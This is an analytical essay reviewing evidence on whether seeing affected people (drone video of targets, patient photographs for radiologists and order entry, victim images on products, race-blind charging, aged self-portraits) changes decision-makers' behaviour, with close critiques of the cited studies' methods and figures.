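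The newest review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, though their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. If that is right, taking part in the killing adds to the guilt and shame that come from seeing it. The review needs to be read with care, however, because one of its tables lists social isolation as a factor that protects drone crews, while the text describes it as a danger.

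### Two strikes that followed hours of watching

Distress is not evidence that crews hold their fire, since Milgram's participants could be upset and still obey. Watching people for a long time can also do little to protect them, as in two American strikes that killed civilians.

On 21 February 2010, US special forces were searching for insurgents in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, when three vehicles seemed to approach them. A crew in Nevada followed the vehicles with a Predator, an older armed drone. The commander of the screeners watching the video at a base in Florida assigned two people to every position because there were so many people to track, according to the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. After several hours, helicopters attacked the convoy, which was carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S.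 releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

The Army general who investigated found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that two children had been seen near the vehicles before the strike. The general also blamed command posts for failing to analyse the situation, and found that the commander on the ground did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles. The commander had waited for hours, but this helped little because the reports reaching him were wrong.

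Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, studied the transcripts of what the American personnel said to each other. He argues that they had already decided a strike was desirable and were looking for what the rules required to justify it:

- weapons in the vehicles;
- men of fighting age, with some way of dismissing the possible women and children;
- movements that they could describe as "flanking", a sign of hostile intent.

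Holder thinks the search for these three things left no room for the possibility that the passengers were not insurgents. He does not claim that anyone knew they were civilians and lied. His report appeared with Article 36, which campaigns for limits on weapons. He acknowledges that one incident cannot show how common the practice is, but the official finding that the crew played down contrary information fits his account. Holder and the official investigation differ over how unusual the crew's conduct was. The general called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), whereas Holder says the investigations treated most of these methods as normal.

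Sympathy for the soldiers on the ground may even have made matters worse. An AC-130 gunship had to leave before the strike, and its commander later told the investigator that he knew the soldiers "would be in greater danger" once it had gone. The aircrews could talk to the soldiers by radio but could only look at the people in the vehicles. Concern for the soldiers would have been a reason to see those people as a threat.

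The second strike took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked the airport during the American withdrawal. US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law of war. He said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer could easily miss the child in real time.

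A sharper picture might have helped in both cases. But confirmation bias leads people to fit new evidence to what they already believe, and eight hours of video gives them a lot of evidence to fit. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the crew's assumptions before a strike. This would change who watches the video and what they are asked to look for, without changing the video itself.

### An uncertain benefit with a known cost

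These two strikes became public because they went wrong. When a crew sees a child and calls off a strike, usually nobody investigates or writes a newspaper story, so the two cases are no guide to how often the video saves someone. Air forces could learn more from the video and crew conversations they routinely record. Holder recommends releasing such material for ordinary operations as well as disasters, which would let researchers compare the strikes crews carried out with those they called off.

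None of the medical studies or investigations described here compares strike decisions made with and without this kind of video. Comparing drones with manned aircraft would not isolate the video's effect, because they fly different missions under different rules. Researchers could test it better in a simulator by randomly assigning trained crews either to watch a target's family life for several hours or to read a plain summary of the same facts, and then counting how many fire. The scenarios would need to include both real threats and innocent people, because a crew that fires less often may also fail to protect someone.

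Until someone runs such a trial, the harm to crews is better documented than any benefit to the people below, though evidence of the harm is still uncertain. Crews need the video to tell a family from a group of fighters, so this harm doesn't justify removing it. Shorter and more regular shifts would probably relieve much of their exhaustion without hiding anything from them.

Someone has to watch the aftermath of a strike to count the dead and learn from mistakes, but it need not be the person who fired. Giving the task to someone else would spare the person who fired some distress, but it would also create a moral buffer of the kind Cummings warned about. Whether that buffer would lead to more deaths depends on whether crews who have seen the bodies are more careful the next time, which the studies of their health did not measure.

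## Patients' photographs beside medical images and orders

Radiologists often never meet the patients whose scans they read. They work on a screen, sometimes from another city, and send a report to the doctor who ordered the scan. A hospital can cheaply show the patient's photograph beside some scans and not others, so researchers could compare radiologists' work with and without it, a kind of comparison nobody has run on drone crews.

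Yehonatan Turner was a radiology resident at Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem when he noticed that he approached ultrasound differently from CT (computed tomography, which uses X-rays to image the body in slices). He attributed this to meeting the ultrasound patients in person, according to Ma's *Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists’ approach to reading* (2008). Turner wanted to know whether a photograph of the patient could have the same effect with CT.

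### One study, four sets of numbers

*The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination* (Turner and Hadas-Halpern, 2008), a conference abstract, describes 267 CT patients who agreed to be photographed. The photograph appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the patient's file. All fifteen radiologists who read the scans reported in a questionnaire that they felt more empathy for the patients and wanted photographs in routine practice. They also thought the photograph had made their reading more meticulous without making it longer.

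Three months later the researchers showed the same radiologists 30 of these scans again, this time without the photographs. They had picked scans with *incidental findings*, abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a kidney cyst in someone with back pain. In 80% of the scans, the radiologists did not report the incidental findings the second time.

Three other accounts appeared in the week of Turner's talk. One is RSNA's *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which hosted the meeting. Another is AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008), from a radiology news site, and the third is Ma's article. The numbers do not match:

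| Account | Patients photographed | Scans read twice | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turner and Hadas-Halpern | 267 | 30 | Incidental findings unreported without the photo in 80% of scans |
| RSNA | 318 | 81 | About 80% of incidental findings unreported without the photo |
| Ma | 315 | Three groups, sizes not given | Higher scores with the photo on all four measures of the report |
| AuntMinnie | Not given | 96, in three groups | 4.01 incidental findings on average with the photo, 2.74 without |

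RSNA warned journalists that researchers keep updating their data until the meeting, which could explain how 30 scans became 81, but it does not explain the gap between the results. If 80% of findings had disappeared in the three-group version, the average would have dropped from 4.01 to about 0.8. Instead, it dropped by about a third, to 2.74. A full paper could have cleared this up, but apparently none had appeared by 2013, when *A Multi-observer Study of the Effect of Including Point-of-care Patient Photographs* (Bhatti, 2013) still cited only the conference abstract.

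### How findings can disappear when the photo has no effect

The 80% figure has a serious flaw, because the researchers re-read only scans on which someone had already reported an incidental finding. Radiologists do not mention every small cyst every time they see it. Suppose they report a certain kind of cyst on 20% of readings, with or without a photograph, and that 1,000 scans each show one such cyst:

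1. On the first reading they report 200 of the 1,000 cysts.
2. The researchers pick those 200 scans and show them again three months later.
3. The chance of a report is still 20%, so the radiologists mention 40 cysts and leave out 160.

So 80% of the findings have disappeared, although the photograph had no effect. If the researchers had also re-read the other 800 scans, the radiologists would have reported about 160 cysts they had left out the first time, and the total would again be 200. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

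Findings differ in how noticeable they are. If *p* is the chance that a radiologist reports a particular finding, and E is the average over all findings, the share of reported findings expected to be missing from a second reading is 1 − E[*p*²]/E[*p*]. For example, if half the findings have a 10% chance of being reported and half have a 30% chance, 75% of those reported the first time will be missing from the second reading. Findings that radiologists almost always report will rarely be missing. Turner and Hadas-Halpern did not measure how often their colleagues repeated a finding when nothing had changed, so these percentages are only illustrative. The photographs may still have had an effect, but a one-way re-reading of selected scans cannot show it.

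### What the three groups add

The version that AuntMinnie described is much better. Turner assigned 96 scans to three groups at random, leaving out cancer and emergency patients, and the radiologists read every scan twice, three months apart. AuntMinnie gives the average length of the reports in words:

| Group | First reading | Second reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 scans | 55.25, with photo | 49.13, without photo |
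| 38 scans | 42.42, without photo | 62.03, with photo |
| 26 scans | Without photo, length not given | Without photo, length not given |

The best comparison is between the first readings of the top two groups, because no radiologist had seen the scans before and assignment was random rather than based on findings. In these readings, reports with a photograph were about 13 words longer. The second readings also differed by about 13 words.

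The reversed order also reveals an effect of time. Taking the photograph away shortened reports by 6 words, while adding it lengthened them by nearly 20. This is consistent with the photograph adding 13 words and any second reading adding about 7. If so, reports from the group that never had photographs should also have grown by about 7 words, but AuntMinnie gives no figures for that group, and Ma reports only that it "showed no consistent patterns".

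Randomising the scans and reversing the order control for regression to the mean and changes over time, but they do not show why the photograph had an effect. The radiologists could see whether a photograph was there, and it was new to them and part of a study that asked about their attitudes, so some may have written more because they felt observed. The photographs also revealed signs of illness, so part of the effect could have come from medical information. Turner had no comparison group that received the same information in words, or an unfamiliar picture of something other than the patient.

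AuntMinnie also reports "an average of" 10 recommendations with the photograph and 3 without it in the first group, and 7 with it and 1 without it in the second. Ten recommendations would hardly fit in a 55-word report, so these numbers are probably totals for each group. If so, they are too small to support strong conclusions.

### Whether more findings help patients

A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging objected that many incidental findings are harmless. Most people have a cyst, a small benign tumour or some variation in their anatomy that they would never otherwise hear about. Reporting it can lead to more scans and radiation, weeks of worry and sometimes a biopsy, only to confirm that nothing was wrong. The radiologist also doubted that radiologists lack compassion without a photograph, since a fracture on an X-ray already looks painful.

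This objection is strong, because none of the accounts of Turner's study mentions a check on whether the additional findings were real or changed anyone's treatment. An extra finding could be an early cancer or a harmless cyst, and both count equally toward the average of 4.01. To show a benefit, researchers would need to get independent experts to grade each finding and then follow the patients.

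A much larger study, *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024), linked photographs to fewer recommendations for further scans. Jeffrey Guenette of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues examined 60,543 reports on CT and MRI scans of the head and neck. For 18.2% of these reports, the patient's electronic record displayed a photograph when the radiologist signed. Radiologists recommended another scan in 7.5% of all reports. The odds of such a recommendation were 15% lower when a photograph was displayed (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), after adjustment for the patient's age, sex, race, neighbourhood deprivation and medical complexity. This is roughly one fewer recommendation per hundred reports.

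Guenette's team did not assign photographs at random. Patients with a photograph on file may be better known to the hospital and have earlier scans for comparison, which could make another scan unnecessary. The team also could not tell whether the radiologists looked at the photographs.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Turner counted findings and treatment recommendations, whereas Guenette counted requests for more imaging. A radiologist who looks more carefully could report more cysts and also feel sure enough not to ask for another scan. However, Turner attributed longer, fuller reports to seeing the patient as a human being, while Guenette and his colleagues suggested that a photograph may make the decision "more subject to personal feelings", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?*.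 If doing more and doing less both count as signs of a personal approach, neither result is a good test of whether feelings were involved. Guenette and his colleagues say further research must determine whether the effect is good or bad for patients.

A photograph may also reveal a patient's race, which could lead to discrimination. Guenette's team found no clear evidence that race changed the association between photographs and recommendations (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.69 to 1.46), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

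### Catching an X-ray filed under the wrong name

Photographs can also help hospitals tell patients apart. Staff sometimes file one patient's X-ray under another's name, for example by scanning the wrong barcode in a busy intensive care unit. A radiologist may then compare chest X-rays of two different people and conclude that one patient has suddenly improved or worsened.

Bhatti tested whether patients' photographs help radiologists notice mismatched X-rays. The participants were 87 radiologists serving as examiners at a national board examination in 2012. Each read ten pairs of chest X-rays, supposedly an older and a newer image of the same person. Bhatti randomly assigned them to see the pairs with or without photographs of the patient taken at the time of each X-ray. Some sets included one pair whose images came from two different people, but nobody told the radiologists to look for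 this. Those without photographs detected 8 of 28 mismatches (29%), and those with photographs detected 23 of 28 (82%). The median reading time was 52 seconds without photographs and 61 seconds with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These radiologists needed to notice that the two photographs showed different people, not to care more about the patients. Every reader who noticed a difference between the photographs said it prompted another look at the X-rays. Fourteen readers said the photographs gave a sense of how well or alert the patient was, and six said the photographs helped with checking lines and tubes.

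The experiment made mismatches far more common than they are in a hospital. Readers who saw a mismatch did so within ten pairs, whereas Bhatti puts the reported rate at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta at about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 examinations. A radiologist who almost never finds a mismatch might stop looking at the photographs, which Bhatti's 20-minute sessions could not measure.

Emory later put cameras on portable X-ray machines. Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*, report that staff noticed one wrong-patient error within the first 350 X-rays and a second shortly before the 8,000th. In one case, a trainee was comparing abdominal X-rays taken six days apart and saw that the photographs showed two different women. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had missed the error by not looking at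 the photograph, which the software placed after the X-rays. A technologist recognised the hospital floor in the background and carried the picture there, and a nurse identified the woman.

Photographs from the same cameras can also contain a lot of medical information. One showed an ulcer on the third toe, so the radiologist knew where to look for a bone infection. Others showed whether a patient was lying down or had a feeding tube. Information like this could improve a report even if the patient's face were covered.

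### Orders in the wrong patient's record

Doctors order drugs, tests and procedures on screen, and can place an order in the wrong patient's record after an interruption or a slip in a list of names. Staff don't report most of these errors. Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*, a copy of a trial's registry entry, mentions an earlier study in which reported errors fell from 12 to 3 a year after a hospital introduced patient photographs, and a different hospital that counted more than 5,000 wrong-patient orders in one year.

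Newer studies use a *retract-and-reorder* measure, which searches the records for a telltale sequence:

1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the clinician places the identical order for a different patient.

For example, a doctor might order an antibiotic for Mr Green, cancel it four minutes later, and then order the same antibiotic for Mrs Brown. Earlier research found that about three quarters of flagged events were real wrong-patient orders. Nobody knows what share of all wrong-patient orders the measure finds.

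The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians corrected themselves, so it records near misses, not harm. A photograph that stops a doctor before ordering lowers the count, but one that the doctor notices just after ordering can raise it, even though the patient is safer. The count also leaves out wrong orders that nobody questions, which are the most likely to hurt someone. The measure is still useful because near misses and harmful errors probably have much the same causes, and because the search doesn't depend on people reporting their own mistakes.

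Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, applied the measure to 2,558,746 orders in a Boston emergency department. Orders placed with a photograph on the screen had 133 events per 100,000, compared with 186 for orders placed without one, or about one fewer event per 1,900 orders. The odds ratio was 0.72 before adjustment and 0.57 after. The photograph appeared in a banner at the top of the record and required no click.

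Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, examined 3,414,770 order sessions at three children's hospitals and found an adjusted odds ratio of 0.60. A session is a run of orders that one clinician places for one patient. They counted sessions because a doctor who opens the wrong record and places five orders has made one mistake, and counting it as five would exaggerate the benefit of preventing it. Salmasian and colleagues repeated their own analysis by session and got an odds ratio of 0.65, so overcounting does not explain their result.

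Neither study assigned photographs at random, and in both the sickest patients were less likely to have one. In Boston, clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with very sick patients, so adjustment made the photographs look more effective. At the children's hospitals, errors were about twice as common in intensive care, and adjustment made the photographs look less effective, moving the odds ratio from 0.52 to 0.60. The similar results after adjustment are reassuring, although unrecorded factors, such as how often someone interrupted the doctor, could still have affected both results.

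Salmasian and colleagues also argue that errors fell as more patients had photographs, but the reported fall is smaller than expected. During the hospital's photography campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by 2.16 percentage points a month. If photographs prevent 53 events per 100,000 orders, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month. The published figure is 0.189, about a sixth of that. Unless the units are misprinted or something else was raising the error rate, photographs explain less of the difference in errors between orders with and without them than the odds ratios imply.

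Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have a photograph on file, so a hospital that relies on photographs may protect them less. The programme also took no photographs of babies under six months, who are hard to tell apart.

### A randomised trial with few published details

Jason Adelman of Columbia University, who developed the retract-and-reorder measure, led a trial that addresses most of these doubts by assigning clinicians at random. In hospitals using the Epic record system, clinicians saw no photograph, one in the banner, one in a pop-up alert that they had to click, or both. Syfrah (2018), a website that copies trial registrations, lists 10,426 participants and dates the main data collection from November 2021 to October 2023.

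The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* that all three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly, and Adelman concluded that adding a pop-up was probably not worth the burden of another alert. AHRQ gives no rates, so its account supports the direction of the effect but provides no estimate of its size.

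This is the best evidence that a photograph changes what clinicians do. It also suggests that the photograph matters more than making clinicians pause, because the banner did not make anyone stop. Making clinicians type a patient's identifiers also reduces errors, as Rzewnicki and colleagues note, but it slows their work. The plan included a second experiment in another record system, Allscripts, to compare pop-ups with and without a photograph. Its result would isolate the photograph's effect even better, but AHRQ does not report it.

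The US government already recommends photographs. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the government's safety guide for electronic records that grades photographs "strong", the grade for practices supported by studies showing improvement. The paper cites a simulation and two large studies without random assignment. Two of its authors, Adelman and Salmasian, helped grade evidence from a field in which they had done research.

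The same revision shows why the trial was worth running. The previous guide advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, because experts expected this to prevent mix-ups. Salmasian and colleagues had also found slightly more errors when clinicians had more workspaces open. But a randomised trial of the restriction found no reduction in errors, and clinicians got around it in risky ways, such as borrowing a colleague's login. The new guide dropped the advice.

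### Recognition and sympathy

Recognition is by far the better-supported benefit. An emergency doctor who has just spoken to an elderly man can see at once that the young woman on the screen is someone else. This requires no sympathy for either patient. Bhatti's radiologists had never met the patients, but they could compare two photographs. A single photograph would have helped them less, unless it clearly contradicted the X-ray, for instance by showing no tube where the X-ray showed one.

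The evidence for sympathy comes from what Turner's 15 radiologists said about their feelings and from a small experiment in which reports were longer and listed more findings. That experiment could not separate the effect of sympathy from that of novelty or medical information. The radiologists' feelings may have been genuine and may have made them more careful, but nobody has shown that patients were better off as a result.

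Patients' photographs could prevent wrong-patient orders by helping doctors recognize patients or by making doctors more sympathetic. To separate these effects, researchers could give each patient in an emergency department a distinctive picture, such as a lighthouse or a red bicycle, that doctors see both at the bedside and on the screen. If these pictures prevented as many wrong-patient orders as photographs of patients' faces, recognition would be enough to explain the benefit.

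The distinction matters outside hospitals because many harmful decisions there don't involve mistaken identity. A clerk who wrongly rejects an insurance claim is usually looking at the right claimant's file, and a moderator who closes an account unfairly has usually opened the right account. A photograph could help in these cases only by changing how the clerk or moderator treats the person, and the hospital studies offer little evidence that it would.

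## Pictures of victims and damage at the point of choice

Meat is a simple test of whether a picture can make people treat someone better. Almost every buyer knows that an animal died for the meat, so they learn nothing new from a photograph of the animal. The photograph also doesn't help prevent mix-ups, as a patient's photograph does in a hospital. If it changes what people choose, it must do so by drawing their attention to the animal or making them feel something for it.

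### A live lamb beside the chops

In *Meat eaters by dissociation*, Kunst and Hohle (2016) showed 187 Americans an advertisement for lamb chops in an online survey. For a randomly chosen group, the advertisement also included a picture of a living lamb. That group reported more empathy for the slaughtered animal and less willingness to eat the chops. Participants rated how they felt about eating the meat on a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 100 (extremely positive). The published statistics imply that the group shown the lamb averaged about 17 points lower, if the two groups were about the same size.

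The picture of the lamb put off only people who had said beforehand that they make at least a moderate effort not to connect meat with animals. The evidence for this difference between people is borderline (p = 0.053), but the difference makes sense, because the picture wouldn't remind people of anything uncomfortable if they are already at ease thinking about the animal while eating it.

Kunst and Hohle's other experiments suggest that the effect can occur without a picture and does not come from sympathy alone. When they replaced "beef" and "pork" with "cow" and "pig" on a restaurant menu, people were also less willing to eat the dishes. In another experiment, 101 people saw a photograph of a whole roast pig, either with its head or with the head edited out. Those who saw the head were less willing to eat the meat, and disgust explained about as much of this as empathy did. Disgust at a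 carcass may put people off a meal, but that is no reason to expect a claims clerk to be kinder after seeing a claimant's face.

In all these studies, people reported what they felt or would do during a single session, with the picture or menu still on the screen. The participants in the lamb experiment ate lamb about once every three and a half weeks on average, so even if they sincerely changed their minds, few meals might have been affected. FORRT, which catalogues attempts to repeat published studies, lists one successful replication, by Earle and colleagues in 2019. That study also measured willingness to eat meat. To find out whether the effect lasts, a supermarket would have to put the pictures on its shelves and count sales for several months.

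Research on warning labels comes a little closer to a real purchase. In October 2021, 3,518 American adults shopped in a simulated online grocery, where some of them saw health and environmental warnings next to red meat. *Effects of red meat taxes and warning labels on food groups selected* reports that the warnings led people to choose fewer items containing processed meat. But nobody had to pay for the food or eat it, and the warnings were not about the animals' suffering.

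### Warnings on cigarette packs

Cigarette packs provide better evidence about behaviour, because smokers take them home and handle them many times a day. Brewer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with adult smokers in North Carolina and California in 2014 and 2015. *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, which draws on the same trial, describes the procedure. Each week for four weeks, smokers brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes. The researchers put pictorial warnings on the top half of the front and back of some smokers' packs and text warnings on the side of others'.

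*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, reports that smokers with the pictures were more likely to try to quit during the trial and more often decided against smoking a cigarette. These are changes in reported behaviour, which none of the meat experiments showed. However, the pictorial warnings were also larger and harder to miss than the text on the side, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures.

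A 2019 paper by Brewer and colleagues, also covered in the review, helps explain why such warnings work. Among its 2,149 participants, pictures increased attention to the warnings, emotional reactions and conversations about them, but changed almost no beliefs or attitudes. The smokers apparently already knew that smoking was dangerous and needed something to make them think about it.

In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) ran a longer trial, testing graphic packs for three months on daily smokers who were not ready to quit. The smokers thought more about quitting, but they did not quit more often or smoke less. In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found an increase in reported quitting behaviours among 1,029 adults in a three-week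 trial.

The two short trials found changes in behaviour, but the three-month trial did not. The pictures may have had less effect as they became familiar, or Strong's participants may have been harder to influence. None of these results establishes that fewer people fell ill.

Most of these pictures also show damage to the smoker, so they are weak evidence about concern for others. The packs in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*, another three-month trial, carried pictures of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and a hole in a throat, and only the baby represented someone other than the smoker. *How pictorial warnings change parents' purchases of sugar-sweetened beverage for their children* reports a more relevant trial, in which parents picked a drink for their child in a small experimental shop. In one group, the sugary drinks carried photographs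 illustrating heart damage or diabetes. In the other, they carried a neutral barcode label that hid the same amount of branding. The photographs changed what parents bought, but they showed a disease rather than the child, and parents hardly need a picture to remember their child.

### Cooks who could see their diners

In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) tested a live view of the person affected. They ran two field and two laboratory experiments in food service, including one in which cooks and diners could see one another on video. They concluded that letting customers and staff see each other improved both quality and speed, although earlier theory held that contact with customers can make staff work less well.

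Buell, quoted on the business site CustomerThink, said that satisfaction rose by 17.3% and service became 13.2% faster when cooks and diners could see each other. When only the cooks could see the diners, satisfaction rose by 10%. At least one other secondhand account gives larger effects, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The 10% is the most useful figure here. When diners can watch the kitchen, they may enjoy the meal more because they see the effort, and the cooks may work harder because they are being watched. Neither explanation applies when only the cooks can see, so seeing the diners seems to have improved the food or the service. This is evidence of changed behaviour, though it was measured through the diners' opinions. The quoted figures don't show whether the improvement lasted once the screens were familiar. The stakes were also low, and the cooks had no reason to want a diner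 to have a bad lunch, whereas an insurance clerk with a quota of rejections has a reason to reject claims.

### Systems that hide the person

People who see someone's face can also judge that person's race, age and looks, and may treat them accordingly. Edelman and colleagues found that hosts on Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes to travellers, were more likely to reject Black guests. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) note in *Blind Justice* that the company then began hiding guests' pictures when they applied to stay. At the time, nobody had studied whether this reduced discrimination.

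Hiding the photograph may not hide someone's race, because a name can also suggest it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research showing that employers are less likely to call back applicants whose names seem Black or foreign, and that women and minorities can get more interviews when résumés are anonymous. The benefit disappears at the interview, when the employer meets the applicant.

Their own study applied the idea to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. In a large American county, software removed names, places, physical descriptions and mentions of race from police reports. The prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded a preliminary decision, then read the whole file and made a final one. Prosecutors who changed their decision had to explain why in writing.

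Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases that went through this procedure and 52% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the cases and between prosecutors, the odds of a charge were about the same (odds ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). The office had shown little sign of racial bias in charging beforehand, so the tool had little to correct. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the differences across racial groups generally small, but the unadjusted rate for Hispanic suspects was 68% with the procedure and 51% without it. This gap could be due to chance, since there were fewer than 500 blind reviews, or to differences between the cases.

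In their preliminary decisions, made after reading only the redacted report, prosecutors wanted to charge 68% of suspects, but they charged 57% after reading everything. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that removing personal details may have made prosecutors more punitive, as the theory of moral proximity predicts. But the prosecutors may also have assumed that the full file would contain more evidence against the suspect, or chosen "charge" when unsure so they wouldn't have to justify switching from dismissal later. The full file added evidence as well as names, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

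Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial that would assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either the usual charging procedure or a blind one, in which prosecutors couldn't see names. They planned to test whether the blind procedure narrowed racial gaps, and whether it reduced prosecutors' empathy and led them to charge more people overall. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) report in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that the trial had recently finished, but they don't give its results.

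California law now requires prosecutors to make an initial decision from a report with race, names and skin colour redacted. In 2025, they ran at least 119,030 cases through software that Walia and colleagues developed. Walia and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could still guess an arrestee's race, using features that an AI model had extracted from 1,445 police reports. The score below is the chance that the model correctly picks out the non-White arrestee when given one White and one non-White arrestee from the same county. Random guessing would score 0.50.

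| Information available to the model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The full report | 0.82 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.70 |
| What remains after also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Only the county, the alleged offences and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

An experienced prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model. Walia and colleagues also point out that a prosecutor who can't see race may assume that every suspect belongs to the group that appears in most local case files. The prosecutor would then treat every suspect the same way, but that treatment could be harsh.

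Hiding race also prevents people from using it to correct an injustice. *Justice without Sight?*, a critique of the California law, cites Hannah Shaffer's argument that some prosecutors knowingly use their discretion to reduce racial disparities. In some cases, showing more has helped. Cato Institute's *Learning About Police Bias* describes a study of North Carolina, where police forces adopted body-worn cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019. The cameras reduced the incarceration rate of Black people by 10.5%. The recordings show faces, but they also give prosecutors an account of the arrest that doesn't depend on the officer's word.

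### A benefit officer who sees the claimant's face

Showing a person is most likely to help when the decision-maker neglects someone who deserves care, and hiding the person when the decision-maker has to treat people alike. Many jobs involve both a risk of neglect and a duty to treat people alike, and a photograph that reduces neglect can make treatment less equal.

Suppose a benefit officer handles 200 valid claims, half from group A and half from group B. The officer is rushed and wrongly refuses some of them because the doctor's letter is on the last page. The office then adds photographs, and the officer feels more sympathy for group A. With invented numbers, the result might be:

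| | Group A wrongly refused | Group B wrongly refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No photograph | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 |
| Photograph | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 30 |

A trial that counted only the total would show a quarter fewer wrongful refusals, but group B would be worse off than before and the office would now be discriminating against them. Any test of a display that draws attention to victims in this kind of work should therefore report errors separately for each group.

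The officer's real failure was missing the letter, and the office could fix that by putting the letter at the top of the file. The office could also state what a refusal would mean for the claimant, for example by noting that she or he has two children and no other income. This might remind the officer of the person without showing a face, although details of someone's life can hint at race too, as addresses do in police reports.

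A photograph would be less risky once the officer has decided and is writing the letter that explains a refusal. Every claimant should get a clear and courteous letter, and by then the officer's sympathy can no longer affect who gets the money. The cooks were in a similar position, since they had to serve every diner and could vary only how well they did it.

If the office wants the face to influence the decision, its officers could follow the same steps as the prosecutors, deciding first without the face, then looking at the full file and explaining any change. In the pilot, prosecutors dropped 95 of their 282 preliminary charges after the second look, but they also charged 49 of the 134 people they had first planned not to charge. A benefit office would need to check whose refusals its officers reversed after the second look, because officers who change their minds only for appealing faces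 would bring the discrimination back.

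## Images of one's own older self

Some designers show people a picture of themselves, altered to look decades older, usually to persuade them to save for retirement. These pictures mostly concern harm to oneself, but they are also relevant to harm to others because they are based on the theory that people treat their older self much as they treat a stranger.

Joseph Butler, an English philosopher, wrote in 1736 that if today's self and tomorrow's were only similar persons, today's self would have no more interest in what happens to tomorrow's than in what happens to anyone else. Derek Parfit later argued that the connection between a person's earlier and later selves can be stronger or weaker, and that it weakens with time. He gave the example of a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues applied this idea to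 retirement saving in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), reasoning that for people who feel estranged from their older selves, saving is like giving money to a stranger.

Psychologists call the sense of connection to one's future self *future self-continuity*. They often measure it by asking people which of seven pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best shows how similar they feel to themselves in ten years' time. Parfit suspected that people neglect the distant future partly because they imagine its pains less vividly. A picture of one's older face might help, because it is specific and looking at it is easier than imagining one.

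A large survey gives the theory modest support. Hershfield and two co-authors analysed the answers of nearly 6,400 Americans who had rated their connection to their future self from 0 to 100. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Wealth Building Behavioral Trait Holds Up in Large-Scale Study*, people with scores well above the average were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have over $1,000 in savings. But having savings may make old age more pleasant to think about, so the savings could be the cause of the higher scores. People who felt more connected did not report planning more, which is odd if the connection works by making them think ahead.

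A picture of the viewer's aged face works more like a victim-salient display than a consequence preview. It shows the person a decision about saving could harm, but it doesn't show what the decision will cause, because people grow old whether or not they save.

### How the pictures are made

Hershfield and colleagues started with front and side photographs of each participant. Software located key points on the face, built a three-dimensional model and changed its shape and texture to simulate ageing. An artist then turned the hair grey by hand, because the program handled only faces.

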